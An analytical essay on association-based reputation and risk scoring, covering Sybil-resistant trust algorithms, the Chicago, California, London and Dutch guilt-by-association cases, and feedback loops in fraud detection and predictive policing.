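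A rule can avoid the proof's conclusion by measuring reputation from a starting point that somebody already trusts. PathRank ranks parties by their distance from that starting point. Every path to the reseller's fake identities runs through the reseller, so none of them can be closer to it than he is. Loiseau lists PathRank as resistant to Sybil identities in both scores and rankings.

Another rule, called max-flow, treats each link as a pipe of limited capacity and scores a party by how much could flow to it from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which honest agents have two links to a cheat's accounts, each with a capacity of 10. The cheat can add any number of fake accounts and put links of capacity 1,000 between them, but no more than 20 can reach them from the honest agents.

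Max-flow prevents a cheat from raising his own score, but he can still lower a rival's. Say the cheat scores 10, while his rival receives 8 directly from the starting point and 5 through the cheat, for a total of 13. If the cheat withdraws his link to the rival, the rival drops to 8 and the cheat moves ahead. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as safe for scores but not for rankings. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) calls it safe for both, which is true only if the cheat cannot withdraw links he has made.

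Stannat and colleagues also found a more expensive gap. Max-flow calculates each score separately, so a cheat with a score of 10 can create 1,000 fakes that also score 10 each. A payment service that trusted every account with $10 could lose $10,000. AgentValve closes this gap by reserving capacity along the path while a payment is unresolved and permanently removing that capacity if the buyer complains. All the fakes therefore share the same limited capacity. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest buyers' potential losses stayed within that limit. The guarantee depends on the starting agents being honest.

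These defences assume, as *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) did to detect fake accounts in social networks, that a cheat can create many identities but few trust relationships with honest people. But an honest newcomer also has few of those relationships. So does an established business in a small community that mostly trades with itself, and on a graph such a community can look much like a cluster of fakes. AgentValve lets a new provider buy its first incoming link, which brings back Friedman and Resnick's entry fee and its burden on the poor.

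### The cost of waiting

A marketplace that ignores an account's connections has to wait for the account to harm someone before acting against it. Suppose 1,000 agents join a marketplace in a month, and fraudsters it has already banned run 100 of them. Each fraudulent agent steals $2,000 before the marketplace catches it. Holding a newcomer's payments for a month would prevent the theft but cost an honest business $100. Refusing the newcomer would cost an honest business $5,000. Suppose also that 80 of the fraudulent agents and 45 of the honest ones share a bank account with a banned user.

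| Policy | Stolen | Cost to honest newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every newcomer | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Hold every newcomer's payments | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Hold linked newcomers' payments | $40,000 | $4,500 | $44,500 |
| Refuse linked newcomers | $40,000 | $225,000 | $265,000 |

With these invented figures, a brief hold on linked accounts does the least damage. Using links lets the marketplace be cautious while holding the accounts of only 45 honest businesses instead of 900. This is the strongest argument for association scoring, and it is a good one. But if a refusal costs an honest business more than about $3,600, refusing linked accounts does more harm than trusting everybody, even though the links are just as accurate.

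Distrust of newcomers ends once they have built up a record, but the florist's link to a fraudster may count against him for as long as the registry keeps it, in every marketplace that consults the registry.

### Evidence about this florist

The florist could accept all of these figures and still object that they describe people like him rather than him. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, examined this objection through a lawsuit. A taxi weaving across the road at night forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. She can't see its colour, but six of the ten taxis in town that night belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. It seems wrong to make Red Cab pay on that basis alone, even though a civil court asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and 60% would seem to be enough.

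Thomson thinks that testimony from a witness who reports seeing a red taxi is a different kind of evidence from the number of taxis Red Cab owns, even if the witness is no more than 60% reliable. If the witness is right, the taxi's redness caused the testimony. By contrast, neither the accident nor Red Cab's ownership of six taxis caused the other. Thomson calls evidence individualized when it has an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute.

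This test separates links that look the same on a graph. When a fraudster opens five accounts and funds them all from one bank account, the shared bank account is a trace of the fraud. But the florist shares a bank account with a fraudster because they have the same accountant. The payment service has to find out which explanation is true, and it can't do that from the link alone. The travel agency's case is easier because its choice of supplier has no causal connection to any fraud of its own.

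Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) replied in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* that courts should not care about this sort of connection for its own sake. They argued that courts should care whether the evidence would probably have been different had the accused behaved differently, because that affects incentives. If Red Cab had to pay damages because of its share of the town's taxis, no matter how its drivers drove, careful driving would not help it in court.

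Thomson's own example involves a company, so the objection was never only about individual people. It doesn't protect software for its own sake, because pausing a booking agent on statistical grounds doesn't wrong the agent, any more than recalling a batch of tyres wrongs the tyres. But pausing the agent may wrong its operator. One might think it disrespectful to treat a florist who runs an agent merely as a member of a group. That complaint sounds odd coming from a multinational, but the argument from incentives applies to both because both respond to penalties.

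It is also compatible with some association scoring. Lowering a supplier's score because it vouched for the reseller gives suppliers a reason to check whom they vouch for. The travel agency, however, has no reason to treat its own customers better if its score is lowered. At most, it has a reason to avoid suppliers with many clients.

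## How often have association-based lists been wrong about people?

An association score can be wrong about a harmless person in three ways. A payment service flagged the florist because he appeared to share a bank account with a fraudster. The link is wrong if a clerk mistyped an account number and the florist never used that account. The link is true but means little if he used the account only because his accountant pays every client's bills from it. The seed is wrong if the supposed fraudster never defrauded anyone.

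These mistakes differ in how many people they hurt and in what it takes to fix them. A wrong link mostly hurts the two parties it connects, and anyone who looks up the original record can correct it. Counting a kind of link that means little hurts everyone who has one, and checking the records won't help because they are accurate. A wrong seed hurts everyone its risk spreads to, but correcting that node can clear them all if whoever acted on the scores hears about the correction.

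Police in Chicago, California and London and the Dutch tax office have made all of these mistakes between them. A single error rate is hard to calculate for most of their lists because nobody has an accurate register of gang members or benefit cheats to compare them with. Chicago's list is the easiest to check because it was meant to predict homicides, which cities count.

### Three of 405 homicide victims

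The Strategic Subject List grew out of the research on shootings among people whom police had arrested together. The Illinois Institute of Technology built it for the Chicago police, and its first version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from the number of first-degree and second-degree links they had to homicide victims. A first-degree link was someone arrested with the person who later died by homicide. A second-degree link was a victim who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. The program counted links from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight.

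The estimated risk rose faster with each additional link. Some people with many links were rated thousands of times as likely to be killed as an ordinary resident, probably more because of the shape of the curve than because of the danger they were in. The designers capped the score at "500+".

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, by following the 426 people the police listed in March 2013. The police had planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone who scored 500 or more, but staff changed the selection based on their own intelligence, so the 426 were not simply the top scorers.

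Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to an earlier victim, not listed | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.029% |
| No arrest record | over 2 million | 85 | 0.003% |

The links helped predict who would be killed. Only about 2% of people with an arrest record had a link to an earlier homicide victim, but they made up about a fifth of the victims with an arrest record. In the odds formula, a link had a likelihood ratio of about ten. The chance of dying by homicide within the year was roughly 1 in 2,700 for people with an arrest record and 1 in 270 for those who also had a link.

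Police protecting everyone with a link would have had to protect about 270 people for each one who was going to die. Narrowing the group to 426 didn't clearly help. The list included three victims, but a group of that size would have included one or two at the rate for linked people who were not listed, so the difference may have been chance. Even if the programme had saved everyone on the list, it would have prevented 3 of 405 deaths.

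The list looks better on a broader measure. In the same year, 6.8% of listed people were either victims of a shooting or arrested for one, compared with 3.2% of linked people who were not listed and 0.2% of previously arrested people with no link. Still, about 93% of listed people had no recorded part in any shooting that year.

### From likely victims to suspects

District commanders received the names with almost no instructions. Most told their officers to visit the people on the list, approach them if they happened to see them, or both. Saunders and colleagues sat in on 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and in about two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, they suggested, among other things, looking for ways to detain listed people for longer, even though a formula had picked these people out as likely victims.

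To test whether being listed made a difference, the researchers compared listed people with linked people who were not on the list, weighted to resemble the listed people in age, arrests, links and other recorded traits. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. After the list was introduced, the city had about four fewer homicides a month than the model would otherwise have predicted. But homicides were already falling, and the researchers found similar drops when they used any of the six previous months as the list's start date.

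Listing did affect arrests. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as a matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on 9 arrests among listed people and 5 in the comparison group, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. Listed people were also 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police, but this extra contact did not explain the extra arrests.

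The police offered another explanation, which was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped them catch people who had shot someone, and Saunders and colleagues allow that it "may have improved justice". But they counted arrests, not convictions, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the nine were guilty. The researchers also can't rule out that being listed somehow provoked violence, though they found no sign of it. The records gave a date for only five of the nine shootings, and four of those happened after the person was listed.

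The first version of Chicago's list had no wrong seeds, because its seeds were people who had been killed. As far as anyone has shown, its links were real too. But the list did not separate dangerous people from those at risk of being harmed, so a real link to a victim could make someone a suspect.

### Later versions and the end of the programme

In August 2016, the Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) correctly pointed out that RAND had studied how officers used the first version and had not tested the prediction model. By then the department was using Version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate. The developers had found that a person's own recent record, such as being shot or being arrested for violence or weapons offences, mattered much more than the people he had been arrested with.

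That defence weakens the case for scoring people by association, because the list's builders got better predictions by relying less on associations. By Version 5 they had dropped the co-arrest links altogether.

Saunders and colleagues report the developers' claim that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version of the list were involved in gun violence over 18 months. If this is right, the later list was far better than the first, and an offer of help to those 400 people would have been well targeted. But a prediction that all 400 would be involved in gun violence would still have been wrong about 284 of them.

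The top 400 were also only about 0.1% of the people scored. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. Anyone arrested in the four years before a calculation got a score, even for a minor offence such as some cases of speeding, but gunshot victims whom police had never arrested did not get one. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and from March 2015, arrest reports mentioned them. The 29% figure covers only the top 400 and does not measure the accuracy of the other 399,000 scores.

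The Inspector General called the scores unreliable. The police had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man's score could leave out two and a half years of his conduct. The model counted arrests as though the person had committed the offence, even if prosecutors had dropped the case or a court had acquitted him. Such an arrest directly raised the man's own score in Version 5, whereas in a network score it would be a wrong seed.

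The police had written that "repeated quantitative evaluations" showed the model was very accurate. The Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated Versions 2 to 5, so the only tests of those versions would be any the developers ran themselves. The police also wrote that no version took account of which gang a person belonged to, but the Inspector General lists gang affiliation among the inputs to Version 5. These statements can both be true if the model used only whether a person was in a gang, though that would still mean judging people by their associations.

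Officers also misread the scores. About 16% of the people with a Version 5 score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. The only training material for commanders dated from Version 3 and described co-arrest links that the developers had since removed. The police closed the programme, which had received $3.8 million in federal grants, on 1 November 2019.

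### Gang members under one year old

Chicago's formula used arrests, but CalGang, a database of suspected gang members shared by police forces across California, relied on what officers chose to write down. In late 2015 it listed more than 150,000 people. To enter someone as a gang member, an officer normally needed two of ten criteria, such as gang tattoos, gang clothing or an admission. Another criterion was having been seen with documented gang members. Officers had used it when first entering 44% of the people in the database, more often than any other criterion except admission.

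*The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (California State Auditor, 2016) checked four police agencies' files on 100 people. The agencies lacked adequate support for listing 13 of those people, and for 131 of the 563 criteria (23%) recorded against the 100. Claims of association were unsupported more often than criteria overall, in 28 of 98 cases (29%). In those 28 cases, the files did not establish that the companions were gang members, and some had no record of anyone else being present.

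A search of the whole database found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police entered them. Officers had listed 28 of them partly for admitting that they were gang members. Somebody had presumably mistyped the dates, but the errors stayed in the database because hardly anyone was checking. The agencies' own audits covered less than 1% of the records.

Multiplying 13% by 150,000 to conclude that 20,000 Californians were wrongly listed would be a mistake, because the auditor took only 25 people from each agency and the results ranged from one unsupported listing in Santa Clara to seven in Sonoma. The auditor also checked whether the records supported each listing, not whether the person was in a gang. If an officer had written that a tattoo was gang-related, the auditor accepted it. The audit may therefore have accepted listings of people who were not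 in gangs, and counted some real gang members as unsupported listings because their files contained too little evidence.

One of the Sonoma entries shows that a true link can be weak evidence. The database recorded that a man had admitted to gang membership when he entered the county jail. In fact, he had told the jail that he was not currently a member and had asked not to be housed with the gang. The only criterion with any support was that he had associated with gang members. That support was an officer's probably accurate report of seeing him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left.

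The auditor also checked the seeds, in this case the gangs themselves. Before police could list anyone as a member of a gang, they were supposed to establish that the gang existed, with at least three members, a shared name or symbol, and a pattern of crime. For eight of the nine gangs the auditor reviewed, the police could not show that they had done this first. When the auditor followed up, the groups did meet the definition. But once a gang was in the system, other agencies in the region could attach people to it, so an error about the gang would have spread to all of them.

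Sonoma's reasoning about offences was circular. When asked why possessing ammunition counted as a gang offence, its administrator answered that it was a gang crime when a gang member did it. But the arrest was supposed to be part of the evidence that the man was a gang member.

The auditor found at least four appeal cases that mentioned the CalGang database in support of expert opinions on gang membership, and three agencies that used it to screen people for jobs or military service. Police officials told the auditor that being listed in CalGang had little effect on anyone, since the database only pointed to other documents and its rules forbade using it as evidence or for job checks.

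### London's low-risk gang members

The Metropolitan Police set up London's Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots and assessed gang membership separately from violence. A person could be listed only if more than one source identified them as a gang member. The police then graded each person red, amber or green, based on evidence of violence and weapons offences and on intelligence about weapons and gang violence. The grades therefore give a rough idea of how many people were listed because of whom they knew rather than because of serious violence of their own.

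Most people on London's Gangs Violence Matrix were rated low-risk. The *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) by MOPAC, the mayor's policing office, found that 65% of those listed in October 2021 were in the green band, the lowest risk level, up from 54% in 2013. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) reported that at any given time, 38% of those listed had a harm score of zero.

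A low score doesn't prove that somebody was listed by mistake. A gang member may not have hurt anyone yet, and more than a third of the people on the matrix in 2021 were in custody, where they had less opportunity to. The problem is how other people used the list. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the police had shared names with outside bodies without separating high-risk people from low-risk ones. A housing officer could therefore learn that a teenager was listed as a gang member without learning that he was graded green.

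The regulator also found that the matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, the same confusion as in Chicago. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from the matrix and continued to monitor them, even when intelligence showed that they were no longer active in a gang. In a later summary, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the regulator accepted that tackling violent gang crime was a valid purpose but described the police's use of the database as unlawful.

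About 80% of the people on the matrix were black. MOPAC tested which characteristics predicted a listing. People who had been robbery suspects were 4.8 times as likely to be listed, and people who had offended in groups were 4.2 times as likely. Black people were still 1.9 times as likely to be listed after the model accounted for offending history, age and sex. The model explained only 30% of the variation in who was listed, so something it left out may account for part of the racial gap.

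The police defended the matrix as a tool that saved lives, and they had some evidence. Among 7,000 people who had been on it, offending rose before they were listed, fell sharply once they were listed, and kept falling after they were removed. The mayor's review also credited the matrix with reducing both offending and victimisation. But police tend to notice people when they are offending most, and many of those people would have offended less anyway, or gone to prison. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of being listed. In Chicago, researchers had a comparison group and detected no protection from being listed.

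The list got shorter but not more precise. After the mayor's review recommended reassessing low-risk people, the number graded green fell by 773, or 37%, between 2018 and 2021. The total number of people on the list fell at about the same rate, so the green share hardly changed.

The Metropolitan Police made the largest cut to the Gangs Matrix only when they faced a legal challenge. They removed more than 1,100 people and promised a complete redesign before the case, which was due to be heard in November 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. Liberty, the human rights group that represented the claimants, reports in *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) that the police conceded that the matrix was unlawful. They stopped using it on 13 February 2024.

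Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on their offences and lists them for a limited time. Ffrench and Whitfield, who criticise it, acknowledge that it is more systematic and that the police do not share it with partner agencies. They also note that 67% of the people on it are black. London, like Chicago before it, moved away from scoring people on their associates and towards scoring them on their own records. This addresses the problem of people being listed because of their friends, but not any bias in how the police record offences.

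### Parents judged by their childminding agency

Of these cases, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal most resembles the travel agency's, because parents came under suspicion through a business they had used.

Many Dutch parents claimed childcare benefit with the help of a childminding agency. When the tax office suspected an agency of arranging fraudulent claims, it opened what officials called a CAF investigation, first into the agency and then into its clients. *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, a compensation guide from Toeslagen, the government's benefits office, gives a typical example of unfair treatment in which officials stopped the benefit of a parent in a group investigation before they had assessed the evidence.

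In network terms, suspicion spread one hop, from the agency to the parent, without weakening. This required a client list but no algorithm.

A crooked agency was a good reason to check its clients' claims, because the agency helped with the paperwork and a claim could be false even if the parent was honest. In this respect, the parents' link to their agency was stronger evidence than the travel agency's link to the ticket reseller, which had no part in the travel agency's bookings. But the tax office treated evidence about the claims as evidence about the parents. An honest parent could be harmed because the agency was a wrong seed, or because it was crooked without the parent's knowledge, in which case the link was real but was weak evidence about the parent's own honesty. Either way, somebody had to look at each parent's own file, and the payments stopped before anyone did.

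*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, calls this group-based method the "80/20" approach, in which the authorities accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents. Two other rules made the consequences much worse. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small error. Toeslagen gives the example of having to repay a full year's benefit because one month's receipt was missing. Parents whom officials judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence also could not repay in instalments. The inquiry concluded that the tax office had wrongly branded parents as deliberate fraudsters, and that its officials too readily treated any error as fraud.

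The office used the same kind of investigation for rent, healthcare and child-related allowances. If an agency that applied on people's behalf appeared to be committing fraud, officials stopped the allowances of everyone it represented. Toeslagen now says there was fraud in only a few cases. It gives no percentage, but this amounts to an admission that an agency's reputation was a poor guide to its clients.

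DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), an account of a second parliamentary inquiry, reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. People lost their homes, marriages broke up, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Not all of this came from guilt by association, because some parents were penalised under rigid repayment rules and the tax office also treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Nobody has published a count of the parents who were accused only because of the childcare agency they used.

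Even the total number of victims is in dispute. The government expected several thousand when it decided to compensate them in 2020, but ended up paying 44,000 people, usually €30,000 or more. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. The government had accepted them because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials had warned from the beginning that many such letters existed, and in 2026 government auditors confirmed that the correspondence records were accurate.

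If NRC's sources are right, up to 24,000 of the people who received compensation were real victims, which is still several times the original estimate. A parent who got a letter may also have suffered from the repayment rules, so the letters alone aren't enough to determine who was wronged. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not work out how many parents it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file.

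## Can a risk score create its own evidence?

A party's score can also become misleading through a feedback loop, even when every record is accurate. If inspectors visit the operators with the highest scores, they find violations that would go unnoticed at operators they don't visit, and the new records raise those scores again. The records then depend on where inspectors went as well as who broke the rules.

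### Two equally careless operators

Suppose two operators break the same rules equally often, and an inspector has a 10% chance of finding a violation on a visit to either one. By luck, the first operator starts with two recorded violations and the second with one. Each day the inspector picks one operator to visit at random, with probability proportional to its recorded violations, so the first operator has a two-thirds chance of being visited on the first day.

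This luck doesn't even out. There is a 1 in 2 chance that the next two violations the inspector finds are both the first operator's (2/3 × 3/4), and a 1 in 6 chance that they are both the second's (1/3 × 2/4). In the long run, the first operator's share of inspections settles at a random level that follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, so the chance of it ending up below any share x is x². The share averages two-thirds, exceeds a half in three cases out of four, and exceeds 90% in about one case out of five.

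After 900 inspections at the average share, the first operator would have about 60 new violations from 600 visits, and the second about 30 from 300. Both rates are 10%, but anyone who compared the totals without dividing by the number of visits would conclude that the first operator was twice as bad.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built this model to study police patrols. An urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. A police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that colour's area. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The officer adds no ball for the other area, and the police learn nothing about it that day.

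The result is more extreme if the two areas have different crime rates. Ensign and colleagues use an existing theorem about urns to show that the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime tends to 100%, however small the difference. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area has about 52% of the crime but eventually gets all the patrols.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. In a typical run that starts with one record for each area, the safer area would still get about a fifth of the patrols after more than a million recorded crimes. Letting old records expire speeds up the process because the newest records, which patrols have just produced, then count for more.

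### Oakland's drug crimes

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the best-known demonstration of the loop, compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly among residents.

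Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, on Oakland's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate for white residents' neighbourhoods, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm reproduced a pattern that was already in the data. This result doesn't involve a loop, because the simulated patrols had not yet changed any records.

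To study the feedback loop, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city grew wider than in a run without the extra crimes. But the researchers assumed the 20% figure and did not measure how much more crime Oakland's officers would have found.

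In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it excluded drug crimes from its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of its product, but in making it PredPol also accepts that the source of the data matters.

Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same Oakland data. The urn started with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded drug crime and 379 for the area with the second most. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols based on estimated drug use, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

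Those runs counted only crimes that officers discovered on patrol. Residents can also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. If discovered and reported crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols, which is three percentage points too many, so independent reports remove most of the distortion in this example. The calculation assumes that reports reflect the true crime rate, which the researchers admit is doubtful. In their simulations, PredPol's own algorithm seemed vulnerable to the loop even with many reported crimes.

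### Discounting what extra visits find

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the violations inspectors find, and discards more of them where inspectors go more often. In the two-operator example, the first operator gets two-thirds of the visits, so the inspector discards two-thirds of its 60 violations and keeps 20. The second operator gets one-third of the visits, so the inspector discards one-third of its 30 violations and also keeps 20. The equal counts now correctly show that the two operators are equally careless.

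In simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right shares. The researchers also applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs, each a year long. The forecasts, which had varied wildly from run to run without the correction, now fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. The correction works on the algorithm's input data, so a buyer could use it without seeing the vendor's code.

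It requires a record of how likely each party was to be inspected, and it assumes that every inspection is equally thorough. An inspector who spends an hour with a low-scoring operator and three days with a high-scoring one will probably find more per visit at the second, even if both operators behave identically. Adjusting for the number of visits would not remove that difference.

### Links that scrutiny discovers

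In a network, an inspection can uncover new links as well as new violations. A 2017 field study by the sociologist Brayne described a points system that Los Angeles police used to choose people to watch. A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, a gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for each police contact. An officer told her that he might stop a high scorer for jaywalking one day and for not signalling the next, adding two points to the person's score.

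Officers recorded these stops on cards that had space on the back for the names of anyone with the person stopped. The department's software could then link those companions to the person stopped and alert officers when one of them next dealt with the police or another agency. Some people who had never met a police officer entered the network because they were a relative, colleague or housemate of someone who had.

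One detective told Brayne he could see how often other officers had searched for a name, and suggested that innocent people wouldn't be looked up very often. By that reasoning, even a search that finds nothing makes its subject look more suspicious to the next person who searches.

An audit two years later found less of a feedback loop than the points formula would suggest. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined a database of 637 people selected under the programme. Staff told the auditors that a contact earned a point only if the incident involved a gun, which would exclude the jaywalking stop. Where the database broke the points down, most people had fewer than five such contacts. Officers who went looking for people on the list, or tried to check on their parole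 or probation, failed to find them about 70% of the time.

But several people had between 20 and 45 contacts, which would be worth as many points as four to nine arrests for violence. For about half of the activity in the database, the auditors could not tell whether the programme had caused it. The loop was probably weak for most people, but the records are not enough to tell whether it was weak for these few.

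Uneven scrutiny can distort an association score even if everybody has the same number of links. Suppose every business has 20 trading partners, and a payment service has flagged 5% of all businesses. The service normally sees only two of a business's partners, but an audit reveals all 20. On average, an audited business has one visible flagged partner, and an unaudited one has 0.1. If the score counts links to flagged parties, the average score is ten times higher for audited businesses, even though they deal with no more flagged parties than the others do.

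Averaging solves that problem, since about 5% of the visible partners are flagged in both cases, but it creates another when some partners are missing from the graph. Suppose the service flags the florist, audits him, and discovers that he sells flowers to a previously unknown wedding planner. He is her only visible partner, so 100% of her visible partners are flagged. Her 19 other partners may all be honest, but the graph doesn't include them. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a work on statistical methods, warns that in networks generally, a missing link is rarely proof that no link exists.

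The florist and the planner can also keep each other flagged. Suppose the service flags anyone with at least 50 points, and gives 50 points for a fraud complaint and 50 for a link to a flagged party. A complaint gets the florist flagged, which gets the planner flagged, and her flag then raises his score to 100. If the service later deletes the complaint because it was a mistake, each still has 50 points for the link to the other, so both stay flagged with no complaint against either of them.

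This happens because the service treats its own flags as evidence. If it discarded the flags and recalculated every score from the original complaints, both scores would fall to zero. Machine-learning systems have a related problem. *PREF-Gate* (2026), which presents a fraud detector based on the fraud rate among a party's neighbours, warns that a party's own label can leak back into its score unless the designer excludes it.

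### Training on yesterday's decisions

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) points out that a fraud team can investigate only some of its cases and may wait weeks or months for results. If the team trains its next model on those results, much of the evidence will come from cases it investigated because of the old model's scores.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied this problem in insurance. Insurers usually investigate the claims that their model rates most likely to be fraudulent. In simulations, insurers who did this could fail to learn the true fraud rates. They appeared to learn them when they chose claims at random but gave those with a higher predicted fraud risk a greater chance of selection.

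Refusing customers can cause the opposite gap in the data, because a refused customer cannot show that it would have behaved well. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that if a lender keeps retraining its model only on applicants it accepted, the model can end up arbitrarily far from the one it would have reached with everyone's outcomes. This can happen even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. Similarly, once the travel agency's payment service refuses to process its bookings, the agency can't extend its nine-year record of no disputed payments.

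Testing a model against past decisions can hide the problem. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks for AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It labeled past couriers as thieves if a risk engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Astra's best model ranked a courier with that label above one without it about 93% of the time. But the history was reliable in only one direction, so the 93% partly measures how well the model imitated the old risk engine. The instructions recommended using this history, and Astra noted in its report that the labels were not independent proof of intent.

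Some designers of network-based fraud detectors deliberately build in feedback. *L2IR* (2026) describes a detector that repeatedly adds its most confident guesses to its training labels. It retrains the model from scratch each round so that early errors don't persist inside it, but a wrong guess that has become a label can still cause errors in the next version. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) makes an untested proposal to strengthen the link between two banks after official records connect them to the same fraud. It presents this "self-reinforcing detection feedback loop" as an advantage, but the official records would include referrals between agencies, which may express only a suspicion.

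Feedback from people who have checked a case is more promising. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) tested several algorithms on two datasets. Adding analysts' judgments improved a standard measure of ranking accuracy by an average of 7.24% on one dataset and 5.32% on the other. Spreading those judgments to related transactions added another 2.19% and 2.07%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the human checks. But a fixed dataset can't show what would happen over several years if the scores determined which transactions the analysts saw.

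### Looking for the loop in real policing

Simulations that use more realistic data give less clear-cut results than the urn. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore based on real crime records. It compared PredPol's method with two versions of ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crimes were densest. One version used the last month of records and the other used at least a year. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance. Residents reported 40% of crimes regardless of patrols.

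Under PredPol, policing became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings the researchers tried. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the longer one. A map of recent crimes can therefore create a feedback loop without sophisticated software. PredPol was still the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings.

The racial effects varied. When PredPol used only records of aggravated assault, patrols shifted towards black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes they mostly shifted towards white ones. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a while. Semsar and colleagues also assumed that patrols do not deter crime. If they do, officers will find fewer crimes in the areas they visit most, which would weaken the loop.

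The main field test found no sign that forecasts made arrests more racially biased. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The three divisions' trials, which partly overlapped, total 249 days with the algorithm's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

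Black and Latino people made up similar shares of arrests whether or not the algorithm chose the marked areas that day. Arrests inside those areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but the areas it chose also had more crime. The ratio of arrests to crimes was about the same in two divisions, and in the third it was lower with the algorithm, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It shows little about whether either method was fair. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, also raised this limitation, noting that PredPol's founders had conducted the research. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

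The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Officers in each division used the algorithm's maps on some days and the analysts' maps on others, chosen at random, so any crimes that extra patrols uncovered could have influenced later maps of both kinds. A loop that affected both equally would not have shown up in the comparison.

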